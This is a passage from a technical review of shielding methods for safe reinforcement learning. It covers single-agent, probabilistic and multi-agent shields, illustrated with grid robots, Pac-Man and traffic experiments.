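This removes the conflict between safety and convergence. To converge, the agent now only has to keep trying the allowed actions, so it can explore them at random from the first step without breaking a rule.

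For the simple safety specifications with a linear-time solution, Wen and colleagues prove that the learned strategy is also optimal, meaning that it earns the highest discounted reward that any strategy satisfying the specification can earn against a worst-case opponent. The proof relies on maximal permissiveness, which ensures that no strategy satisfying the specification uses the deleted actions, so deleting them cannot remove the best such strategy.

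Their games have no chance events or simultaneous moves, but both steps extend to stochastic games. The marking procedure already covers every chance outcome, and minimax-Q averages rewards over chance. With simultaneous moves, the agent may have to randomise among its allowed actions to earn the most reward, even though randomising does not make it safer.

In the main experiment, a learning robot and an opponent robot take turns moving on a square grid and must never collide. The opponent must move to a neighbouring cell on each turn, while the learning robot may also stay where it is. The learning robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its move leaves it diagonal to the opponent, but it has to discover this by trial and error.

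| Grid | States in the smaller game | Time to compute allowed actions (s) | Learning time (s) | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 120 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 432 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 |

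On the 4 × 4 grid, Wen and colleagues could compare the learned values with a known upper bound. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that is diagonal after every move earns a total of 10, and each step of delay before it is first diagonal multiplies the maximum by 0.9. The learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which equal the maxima for delays of zero, one, two and three steps.

The state counts show that the safe set is simple. On the 10 × 10 grid, two robots can occupy different cells in 9,900 ways, and in 360 of these they are neighbours. The smaller game keeps all 9,900 positions for the learning robot's turn but only the 9,540 non-neighbouring ones for the opponent's, for a total of 19,440. The permissive strategy therefore only has to prevent the learning robot from ending a move next to the other robot. Yet the computation took 300 seconds for a game with only about 80,000 transitions.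 Most of that time is probably due to the general-purpose synthesis tool rather than the game itself, so the table is weak evidence of how far the method scales.

### Requirements that something eventually happens

A safe agent may achieve nothing. If the forklift blocked the aisle forever, the robot would satisfy its specification without ever getting back to the dock. A designer may therefore also want to require that something good *eventually* happens, which is called a liveness requirement.

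Such requirements generally have no maximally permissive strategy. Wen and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent earns 10 for each step in the first state and nothing in the second, but must eventually visit the second. The agent may wait in the first state for any finite number of steps, but not forever. A rule that always allows waiting also allows waiting forever, while one that forbids waiting after some number of steps excludes strategies that wait a little longer and still satisfy the requirement.

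There is no optimal strategy either. Suppose the agent cannot return from the second state and the discount factor is 0.9. Leaving at once earns 10, leaving after ten more steps earns about 69, and never leaving earns 100 but breaks the requirement. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory, but with discounted rewards even that does not help, because waiting one more step before leaving always earns more.

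One remedy is to turn "eventually" into a deadline, which makes it a safety requirement. Wen and colleagues tested this on the 3 × 3 grid by requiring the learning robot to visit one of two corner cells again and again. A counter counted the moves since the last visit and had to stay below a maximum. A higher maximum makes the strategy more permissive.

| Maximum counter value | Best discounted reward | Learning time (s) |
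|---|---|---|
| no counter | 5.74 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 |

The row without a counter gives the results for a memoryless permissive strategy for the original requirement. This strategy satisfies the specification, but it excludes so many good strategies that the robot earns little more than half of the possible 10. A counter of 4 raised the reward by 41 per cent without increasing the learning time. After that the gains shrank. Raising the counter from 14 to 20 more than tripled the learning time and added only 0.16 to the reward.

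Another remedy is to accept success with probability one instead of on every run. In the two-state example, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step eventually leaves with probability one, and it earns about 92 on average without memory. Wen and Topcu proved a general version for turn-based stochastic games in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications*. If a certain type of automaton can express the specification and the agent can satisfy it, some memoryless strategy satisfies it with probability one and comes as close as desired to the best discounted reward.

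*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to correct policies after training. The method raises the probability of actions that make progress towards the requirement, by an amount that the user can change during operation. A user might increase this amount when a robot with a low battery has to reach a charger soon. The method requires the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

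### From permissive strategies to shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turned the permissive strategy into a separate component, the shield, which works alongside almost any learning algorithm. They note that the method of Wen and colleagues does not work with function approximation, such as neural networks, and that the computation it needs depends on the whole game. A shield requires only an abstraction, which is a simplified model with finitely many states that allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more.

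The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

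The specification needs six states to keep track of the valve, and the abstraction has one state for each litre. Combining them, and adding one state for failure and one for behaviour that contradicts the abstraction, gives a game with 602 states. Marking the unsafe states, working backwards from failure, produces the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, it opens the valve until the water reaches at least 4 litres. The model does not include the heater.

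Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if the action would have a positive chance of leading to a violation in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. The shield can still block harmless actions, because the real environment may be a different one that also fits. This happens more often when the abstraction is coarser.

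### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of currently allowed actions, called an action mask, and the agent picks from that list. If it acts after, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

With a mask, the learner still chooses the action, but its learning algorithm must support masking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several popular algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that support it. A shield placed after the choice works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The agent needs no information about the shield.

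Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from an action that the shield replaced. The agent can receive a penalty for the blocked action, which teaches it to avoid that action without causing harm. Or it can credit the blocked action with the reward that the replacement earned, so it may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely because the shield always corrects them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

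They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. This gives the agent more influence over the replacement and lets it update its estimates for several actions at once.

Single-agent algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. For this to hold, the agent must see the shield's state where it matters, and the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. The argument treats other players as part of the environment, so it does not cover several agents that learn at once.

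### What the shields achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several small tasks:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls and, in one of the two grids, a moving opponent. The shields took at most 2 seconds to compute, and only unshielded learners incurred penalties for violations.
- **Driving.** A car controlled by a neural network had to circle a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.
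- **Water tank.** Shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early. It prevented all violations of these rules but did not improve the score.

In the version published in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced Seaquest with a maze like Pac-Man's, in which the agent had to visit every cell without meeting a ghost. The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode, presumably because no collision could end the game early.

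How the shield handled blocked actions also affected the reward. In the grid with the moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse routes but were just as safe.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* later reported a test with a worst-case opponent, in which a drone delivered packages while a second drone could try to ram it. Over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded drone never collided and learned in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled collision avoidance, the hard part of the task.

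### How much the designer has to know

The main objection to this approach is that the designer needs a correct model of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback but consider it unavoidable, because if an action's safety depends on the state, the information about which actions are safe has to come from somewhere. They add that a shield needs only the part of the model that concerns safety.

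Their examples support this reply as far as the model's size is concerned. The tank's shield leaves out energy, and the car's shield records only which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. In the drone example, the designer can leave out the temperature and the destination. The shield also needs only a list of what an opponent could do, not rewards, probabilities or a prediction of what the opponent will do. Even so, the safety-relevant part of the model can be large. With two robots on a grid, the number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, and each further robot multiplies it again.

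The reply is less convincing about whether the model is *correct*, as the warehouse shows. If the designer leaves out just the transition in which the robot skids, the calculation treats the ramp as safe, the shield allows the shortcut, and the safety guarantee is lost. An overcautious designer might instead add a transition in which the forklift can push the robot from the aisle into the corner, whatever the robot does. The calculation then marks the aisle, and after it the hall, because both ways out of the hall now lead to marked states. The robot can only stay safe by waiting in the dock forever, which makes it useless.

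Shields can also become less restrictive when their model turns out to be wrong. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the abstraction, but it is a poor rule for a real machine. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback, such as braking or landing, for when the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

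The experiments do not test any of this. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to rely on sensors, and a shield cannot correct a faulty reading. So it seems sensible to keep a penalty for crashes even with a shield. The penalty would teach the robot to avoid a ramp wrongly marked as safe in the model, but only after it has crashed there.

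## Shields that allow a small, stated risk

A shield that permits no risk is of little use when every available action carries some, for example because sensors and brakes occasionally fail. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a model without such faults is too optimistic, while one in which they always happen is too pessimistic to give useful results. The designer can instead include each fault with its probability and limit the risk the agent may take. The program Tempest computes such shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) extended it with reliable calculations for stochastic games with several players.

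### The risk of an action

Tempest works with turn-based games. The designer divides the players into those whose actions the shield controls and those it treats as opponents. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ against a worst-case opponent. It is 1 in an unsafe state. The risk of action $a$ is the average of this number over the possible next states:

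$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The value $v(s)$ is the lowest risk of any action in a state where the agent chooses, and the highest risk of any action in a state where the opponent chooses. The risk of an action is therefore the chance of eventual harm if the agent takes it and then plays as safely as it can.

The designer also sets a threshold $\delta$, and the shield allows every action whose risk is at most $\delta$. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk in that state, since the agent must act.

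The warehouse from the previous section shows the effect. A robot that takes the shortcut drives up a ramp, where it has a 1 per cent chance of skidding into a corner. There it picks a side, and it crashes if the forklift comes from the same side. Here the forklift chooses after the robot, which makes the game turn-based and means the forklift can always cause a crash in the corner.

| Action | Risk | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 per cent |
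|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: detour | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| Hall: shortcut | 1% | blocked | allowed |
| Ramp: drive | 1% | allowed as fallback | allowed |
| Ramp: brake | 100% | blocked | blocked |
| Corner: left or right | 100% | allowed as fallback | allowed as fallback |

The threshold limits nothing in the corner, where the robot faces a certain crash whatever it does.

A shield can also measure risk over a limited number of steps. For example, Tempest accepts the query "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps". Games in which every step carries the same unavoidable risk need this step limit. Without it, every action has a risk of 1, so no action meets the risk threshold and the shield's fallback allows them all.

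### Why the computed risk needs an upper bound

Programs usually compute $v$ by value iteration. They start with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly apply the equations above. The estimates rise towards the true risks but may never reach them. Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that common tools stopped when two successive estimates were close together, which can give arbitrarily wrong results.

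Suppose a robot on a ledge cannot leave it and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step. It will eventually fall, so its true risk is 1. The first round of value iteration raises the estimated risk from 0 to 0.0001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would stop there, and a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent would let the robot step onto the ledge. Value iteration started from 0 never overestimates the risk, so any error is in the dangerous direction.

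A shield therefore needs an upper bound as well. A program can compute one by starting from 1 instead of 0 and working down, but this bound can get stuck. If the opponent can move back and forth between two positions, the estimate for each may stay at 1 only because the other is still 1. With a single decision-maker, the program can merge the two positions into one. In a game, the two players may prefer different ways out of the loop, so its positions can have different values and merging them can give wrong answers.

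Kelmendi and colleagues found the first method for games that makes both bounds converge. It keeps the original positions and analyses the loops between them to bring the upper bound down. The program can then stop once the gap between the bounds is as small as the user wants. Previously, value iteration in games could guarantee a result only after a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the number of states. Pranger and Könighofer built a later version of the method into Tempest, which now uses it by default.

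### A slippery cliff and a patrolling opponent

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on two small grids, using PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO builds on. They averaged the results of five training runs for each setting.

On the first grid, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Sloping tiles made it slip north or south with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. A tile that sloped towards neighbouring lava carried a risk of at least 0.1, so shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both kept the agent further away. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it also learned to earn reasonable rewards, but it kept falling in throughout training.

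The rewards can explain this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that is three steps shorter is worth about 3 per cent more. A 1 per cent chance of falling in lowers the expected return by only about 2 per cent, because an agent that falls in loses the reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1. The riskier route is therefore the better choice, and more training would not change that.

On the second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. It lost 1 unit of reward when caught and 0.01 at every step. With the shield's threshold set to 0, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the number of catches kept rising.

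These results show that a shield can speed up learning, but they are a weak test of its worst-case guarantee. The slippery grid has no opponent. On the other grid, the shield accounts for any move the opponent could make, but the opponent followed a fixed patrol route. The software also generated each shield's model directly from the grid, so the model could not contain the errors that a model of a real warehouse could. Tempest still has to list every state individually, so it only works for small state spaces.

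### Earlier results in Pac-Man

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) used a relative threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield allows an action if $\delta$ times the action's risk is no larger than the lowest risk available in that state. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, at $\delta = 0$ all of them do, and at $\delta = 0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so this shield needs no fallback. But if that action has a risk of 40 per cent, the shield with $\delta = 0.5$ also allows one with a risk of 80 per cent.

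They tested it on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They counted how ghosts moved in small mazes and turned the counts into probabilities, rather than assuming the ghosts would always make the most dangerous move. The shield used a ten-step lookahead. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
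|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze but hardly helped the player win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. Another likely cause is that they computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. This can underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

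On a single processor, computing the shield took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. A second experiment suggests that a shield does not need to cover every state. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the learner only at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

### Small risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the shield lets the warehouse robot take the shortcut on every trip, and the probability of at least one crash in 100 trips is about 63 per cent.

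This happens because the risk of an action is calculated on the assumption that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. The robot could wait in the dock forever after its first trip, but a learner that earns rewards for deliveries will not. Pranger and Könighofer state that their shield enforces the chosen threshold whatever the environment does, but for a positive threshold this is true only of each action followed by safe play, not of a run in which the agent keeps taking permitted risks. A threshold of 0 avoids the problem, provided the run starts in a state where zero risk is possible.

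*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a chain of four steps. At each step, the agent can take action $A$, which is harmless, or action $B$, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take $B$ only once. A shield that checks each action separately allows $B$ every time, because the agent could still choose $A$ from then on. An agent that always takes $B$ therefore gets past the shield with a total risk of about 0.34. To prevent this, the shield must track whether the agent has already taken $B$.

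Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could make harm very likely. They considered a stricter shield that assumes the agent will make the worst choices after the current one, but noted that it could block every action. In the warehouse, this shield would treat even leaving the dock as a certain crash, because the robot might then take the shortcut and brake on the ramp.

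*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the threshold change from step to step and requires the thresholds to add up to the permitted total. For a run of $T$ steps with a total of $\epsilon$, the total can be split evenly, so that each threshold is $\epsilon/T$. If the agent could avoid all risk from the start, its total risk then stays within $\epsilon$. But an even split can leave much of the permitted risk unused. With a total of 1 per cent over 100 trips, each trip gets 0.01 per cent, so the robot may never take the shortcut, even though taking it once would stay within the total.

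### A risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide when to spend its risk. They add a number $q$ to the state, the risk that the agent may still take. It starts at the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state, and these budgets must satisfy

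$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. The first condition keeps the average of the new budgets within the old one. The second ensures the agent can always stay within its budget by playing safely.

Suppose the warehouse robot may take a total risk of 2.5 per cent, and count the corner as a crash. On the first shortcut, the robot reserves a budget of 1 for the corner, which uses up $0.01 \times 1$. The remaining 0.015 goes to the other outcome, which has probability 0.99, so the robot returns to the dock with a budget of about 0.0152. After a second shortcut it has about 0.0052 left, less than the 0.01 needed for a third. It can still choose at random, taking the shortcut with a probability of 52 per cent and the detour otherwise.

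The guarantee holds because every unsafe state requires a budget of 1 and the average budget never rises above its starting value. The chance of reaching an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed that value, during or after learning. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under this shield also earns the highest reward of any policy within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with risk limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent on six small tasks, including a Pac-Man maze with one ghost and more than 100,000 states. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. It also collected more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the single-agent counterparts of MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. On two bridge-crossing tasks, it learned much more slowly than an unrestricted agent because the most direct route was too dangerous.

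The budget is a continuous number, so the agent has to learn over a larger set of states and actions. The proof also covers only a single agent that knows all the safety-relevant probabilities. The proof should extend to turn-based games if the budget covers every move the opponent might make, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not prove this.

### Budgets without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that needs no probabilities in advance. A neural network, the backup critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's planned choice would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the expected cost is 8 for the plan and 2 for the safest action, and the budget is 5. Leaving discounting aside, the shield then follows the plan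 half the time and takes the safest action otherwise.

The guarantee is weaker than that of the shield with a known model. It limits only the expected cost, and it depends on the largest error $\Delta$ of the critic:

$$\text{expected cost} \ \le\ \text{starting budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic error of 0.1 adds 20 to the permitted cost. The cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10, so the bound is useful only if the critic is very accurate. An untrained critic is unlikely to be that accurate, so the guarantee is weakest at the start of training.

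In practice, ProSh did better than the bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds for each. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks where robots drove in circles. On the two navigation tasks, it stayed within the limit on average but not reliably. PPO-Saute was the only method that reliably stayed within the limit on those tasks, but it earned hardly any reward there.

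### Lists of actions that limit the whole run

For turn-based stochastic games, *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) keeps a list of allowed actions for each state but chooses all the lists together. Every way of picking actions from these lists must respect the limit for the whole run, whatever the opponent does. This extends permissive strategies from zero risk to limits on probabilities and expected costs.

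In their example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way, and the expected number of moves must not exceed 5. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east and then south takes 5, so the robot can choose freely between south and east at the start. The only action the lists must leave out is a move back north.

With zero risk, one set of lists contains all the others, but this is no longer true once some risk is allowed. In the four-step chain, a fixed list can allow the risky action $B$ at any one of the four steps, but only one. Dräger and colleagues let the designer attach a penalty to each blocked action and then look for the lists with the smallest total penalty. Finding these lists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, whereas a zero-risk shield can be computed efficiently. The solvers they use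 produce better lists as they run, and each set keeps the risk within the limit, so the designer can stop early.

The lists also fix in advance where the agent may take its risk, whereas a budget lets the agent decide during the run which step justifies it.

### Two doors and one guard

All these lists assume that players take turns. If players move at the same time, the safest behaviour may be random, which a list of allowed actions cannot express. Suppose an agent must leave a room through one of two doors while an opponent chooses one to guard. They choose at the same time, and the agent is harmed if it picks the guarded door. As in the warehouse corner, choosing by coin toss halves the risk the agent would face if the opponent could predict its choice.

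A shield that allows both doors does not force the agent to choose between them by coin toss. The agent may still learn to use the left door every time, perhaps because it earns slightly more there. If the shield allows only one door, the guard knows to stand at that door.

The fallback can even increase the risk. Suppose that using a guarded door always causes harm on the left, but only half the time on the right. Using the left door one time in three limits the risk to 1/3, whichever door the opponent guards. Considered separately, the left door has a worst-case risk of 1 and the right door a risk of 1/2, so neither passes a threshold of 40 per cent. The fallback then allows only the right door, which raises the risk from 1/3 to 1/2, although a policy within the threshold exists.

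A shield for such a game has to control the probabilities of the actions. It could do this by drawing the list of allowed actions at random, for example by offering only the left door one time in three and only the right door otherwise. Dräger and colleagues also study random lists, but they use them to give the agent more freedom in turn-based games, where safety alone does not require them. ProSh also changes probabilities instead of blocking actions, but its model has no worst-case opponent.

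### Predicting other drivers

Carr, Jansen and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a zero-risk shield needs only the list of possible transitions. A shield with a risk threshold also needs their probabilities. If the designer assumes that the warehouse robot skids 1 per cent of the time but it actually skids 2 per cent of the time, a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent allows twice the intended risk. A designer who does not know a probability can let the opponent choose the outcome, as Tempest permits, but the robot in the model would then skid every time.

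This pessimism is a particular problem in traffic, where a worst-case driver could ram any car within reach. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) therefore predict what other drivers will probably do. They model an intersection without traffic signals as a stochastic game in which the learning car can wait or pull out at one of three accelerations.

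Before each choice, the program assumes that every other car will keep its current speed, predicts its position, and draws a zone around it that grows with time. It blocks an acceleration if the learning car's zone would overlap another car's before the learning car has crossed. If it blocks every acceleration, the car waits at the intersection. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of cars and time steps, whereas checking every combination of actions would take exponential time.

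Isele and colleagues also show that a car leaves its zone with probability at most $1/(2k^2)$ if the zone extends $k$ standard deviations from the predicted position. For $k = 3$, this limit is 5.6 per cent. They then assume that drivers also steer or brake to avoid a crash, which in their example widens the margin to 7.6 standard deviations of the remaining random error and lowers the limit to about 0.9 per cent per car. Halving the usual bound of $1/k^2$ is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Neither limit applies to a driver who wants to cause a crash.

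Isele and colleagues trained one network to keep its distance from other cars and another to make them brake as little as possible, each on 20,000 simulated crossings. No collisions occurred during training. Both networks learned to use the choices that the mask allowed. For example, the distance-keeping network often let a car pass in light traffic but took the first safe gap in heavy traffic. They also tried this network on a real car at a junction in California.

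Twenty thousand crossings without a collision suggest an average collision rate below about one in 6,700 in that simulator. The simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model with some random imperfections, and they braked when the learning car pulled out in front of them. A real driver who is looking at a phone may not brake, and the constant-speed prediction would be the same for that driver as for an attentive one.

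## Shields for several agents that learn at once

A shield for a single agent has to treat every other agent as a possible opponent or predict what it will do. In a team, the designer can give the other agents shields too, so each agent can rely on its teammates being restricted. These shields have to be compatible, because safety depends on the joint action.

### One shield for the whole team

The most direct solution is a central shield, which checks every agent's choice before any of them acts. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for learning teams. The method treats the whole team as one player and computes the safe joint actions for each state. When the agents choose an unsafe joint action, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Only the agents whose actions it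 changed receive a penalty.

Suppose two robots are in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and one stays while the other tries to move towards it. The shield makes the second robot stay too, and penalises only that robot. The shield's model contains only the distance between the robots and how their moves change it, so the robots still have to learn the map and how to reach their targets.

The computation needed for a central shield grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

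The shield worked well with two robots. On four maps, each robot had to reach its own target without hitting the other. The robots used CQ-learning, in which agents learn separately and take each other into account only where conflicts arise. The table gives averages over ten runs, taken from test episodes after 1,000 training episodes. The last column is for factored shields, which the next subsection explains.

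| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

No shielded run had a collision, and the central shield raised the reward on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested higher collision penalties in place of a shield. None of these penalties prevented all collisions when the robots used independent Q-learning, in which each robot learns as if it were alone. On two maps, high penalties led the robots to stop trying to reach their targets.

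### Dividing the shield by place

Robots at opposite ends of a warehouse cannot collide, so one shield does not need to monitor both. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also proposed factored shields, each of which monitors only the agents currently in its region. An agent can cross into another region only if its current shield allows it to leave and the other region's shield allows it to enter. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

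For example, in a corridor of six cells, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. If a robot in cell 4 tries to move to cell 3 while another robot is there, the first shield blocks the move and the robot stays in cell 4. The second shield must allow for this, or it might let a third robot move into cell 4 at the same time. Each shield therefore assumes that an agent trying to leave the shield's area may still be in the same cell at the next step.

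Factored shields made it possible to shield four agents. In two navigation tasks, four particles had to cross an open area to reach their targets. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded learners collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Learners with factored shields never collided, though they earned less reward than the unshielded learners in the second task. Factored shields can also delay agents at the borders between shields, and on the MIT map, agents with factored shields earned only about half as much reward as agents with a central shield.

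The designer must draw the regions by hand, and the saving disappears if many agents gather in one region. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* instead proposes shields that merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such dynamic shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

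### What agents lose when they choose alone

Central and factored shields must both collect the agents' choices before any agent moves, which requires fast and reliable communication at every step. Without such communication, each agent needs its own action mask, and every combination of actions that the masks allow must be safe. Such a set of masks is called a decentralised shield.

A small change to the power-line game shows what this can cost. Machine 1 running high while machine 2 runs low now pays 3.5 instead of 2:

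| | Machine 2 low | Machine 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1 low** | 3 | 2 |
| **Machine 1 high** | 3.5 | 4, and the line overloads |

A central shield blocks only high/high, so the team can still earn 3.5. Cautious masks allow only actions that are safe whatever the other machine does, so they still leave both machines with just "low", as in the original game. This now lowers the team's reward to 3.

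The team can recover the lost reward if machine 2 promises to always run low. A promise here is a restriction that one agent's shield enforces and the other agents' shields assume. Machine 1 can then run high safely, and the team earns 3.5 again.

Even with promises, two separate masks cannot allow everything that the central shield allows. If machine 1's mask includes "high" because high/low is safe, and machine 2's includes "high" because low/high is safe, the machines may choose high/high, which is unsafe. One mask must therefore exclude "high". The best reward is 3.5 if machine 2's mask excludes it, but only 3 if machine 1's does. A decentralised shield therefore needs a way to decide which agent to restrict, and that decision affects the best reward the team can get.

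### Enlarging the masks one action at a time

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave this decision to the order in which a program considers the agents. Their method turns a central shield into separate masks:

1. For each state of the central shield, pick any safe joint action and allow each agent only its own part of it.
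2. Take the agents in some order and consider each one's other actions in turn.
3. Add an action to the agent's mask only if every combination of it with the actions in the other agents' current masks is safe.

In the modified power-line game, the program might start from low/low. If it processes machine 1 first, it adds "high" to machine 1's mask, because high/low is safe. It then rejects "high" for machine 2, because this would allow high/high, so the team can earn 3.5. If it processes machine 2 first, only machine 2 gets "high", and the best reward is 3. Melcer and colleagues say that one agent has the "right of way" and the others must accommodate anything it may do. The program doesn't take rewards into account, so it may well give the right of way to the machine that leads to the lower reward.

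A shield's state may depend on past actions, so the method also has to ensure that agents can track that state. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see only whether water flows. If no water flows through a teammate's valve, the valve may be closed, or it may be open and dry by chance. An agent that cannot tell the difference may not know which mask applies next. The program therefore also rejects an action if adding it would leave the next shield state ambiguous.

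In a grid world with two robots and 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state, while the separate masks allowed 22.07, about 5 per cent fewer. In a second task, where two particles have momentum and need time to stop, using separate masks reduced the average from 21.67 to 20.81. These averages cover every state of the shield, including those where the agents are far apart and can take almost any action. Most of the loss occurs in states where the agents are close together and coordination matters most.

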